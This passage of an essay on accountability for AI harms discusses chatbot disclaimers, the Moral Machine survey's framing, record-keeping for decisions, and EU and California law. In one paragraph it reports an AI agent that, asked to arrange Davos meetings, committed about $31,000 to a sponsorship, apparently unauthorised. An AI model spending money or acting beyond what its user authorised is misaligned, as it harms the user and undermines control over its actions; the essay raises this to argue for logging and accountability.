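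When a chatbot makes a mistake, the blame is likely to fall on the user instead of the developer. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that the small print under ChatGPT's replies, which tells users to check important information, shifts the work of verification onto them. They accept that users have some responsibility, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, but they object that blaming users distracts attention from design. A company that fits its system to a survey can also blame the public, which is convenient for the company because nobody can sue, dismiss or cross-examine several thousand anonymous respondents.

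A survey's framing can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) argues that the website helped shift attention away from how people and machines should share responsibility, including in partially automated cars, which a human still has to supervise. She calls this a major loss for society, policymaking and research, and thinks it was foreseeable because the shift was built into the questionnaire.

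Her point about the questionnaire is easy to confirm. Visitors could only pick one of two outcomes for a driverless car, so they couldn't answer that the manufacturer should have prevented the brake failure or that a human should have been ready to take over. It is harder to tell how much this restriction changed the wider debate. Some of the Moral Machine's creators did return to the question later, in the experiments on drivers who share control with a machine, but those experiments probably reached far fewer people than the website.

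The Moral Machine doesn't ask who should be held responsible for a crash, so a company that copies its format will collect thousands of opinions about whom the car should hit and none about who should answer for it. The company could easily add a question about responsibility, though it might not like the answers.

### Records that lead to a person

An outsider can sort out these excuses only if somebody wrote down who decided what. For a car fitted to a survey, the useful records would be these:

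| Decision | What to record, with the name of whoever approved it |
|---|---|
| Population and questions | Who took part, the exact wording, and options left out, such as a backup brake |
| Combining the answers | The rule, the alternatives considered and the size of each majority |
| Raters | Their instructions and any checks for careless work |
| Training and testing | The version of the data, the test results and the known failures |
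| Overrides | Each departure from the majority, and the reason for it |
| Release | Objections from staff, and the reasons for going ahead |
| Use | The software version, sensor data, warnings and maintenance history |

The records should name the people who had duties, but they don't have to identify respondents, who have no duty to answer for the crash. Naming someone doesn't prove that person guilty, and it can protect a junior engineer whose warning a manager ignored.

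Yao proposes something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A log of the exchanges between user and agent can show where the agent departed from its instructions. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. The log would help a court see whether he had authorised the sponsorship. But it starts when the user begins using the agent, so it wouldn't show who trained the agent or why.

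Current law requires some of these records. The EU's AI Act requires the most, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software. Their developers must document the main design choices and the source and labelling of the training data, and the people responsible must sign and date the test reports. The systems must also log events automatically, and Htin notes that developers must report serious incidents to the authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for systems like hiring software to as late as December 2027, so the supplier of the airline's software might not have to keep these records yet.

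Most of those requirements don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle laws. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require them to record events such as collisions and failures. These recordings can show what a car did, but they don't identify who decided it should act that way.

Yao writes that California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also requires their developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither that law nor the state's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy requires a car company to record who chose its survey questions. The pedestrian's lawyer could demand internal emails and question employees under oath, but that works much better if somebody wrote the reasons down at the time.

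The EU's new rules on disclosing evidence in product liability cases have a similar weakness, because a company can disclose only records that exist. If the company never recorded who left the $60 backup brake out of the survey, it may have nothing to disclose. A law requiring the company to keep a record naming that person would give the pedestrian someone to ask about that decision.
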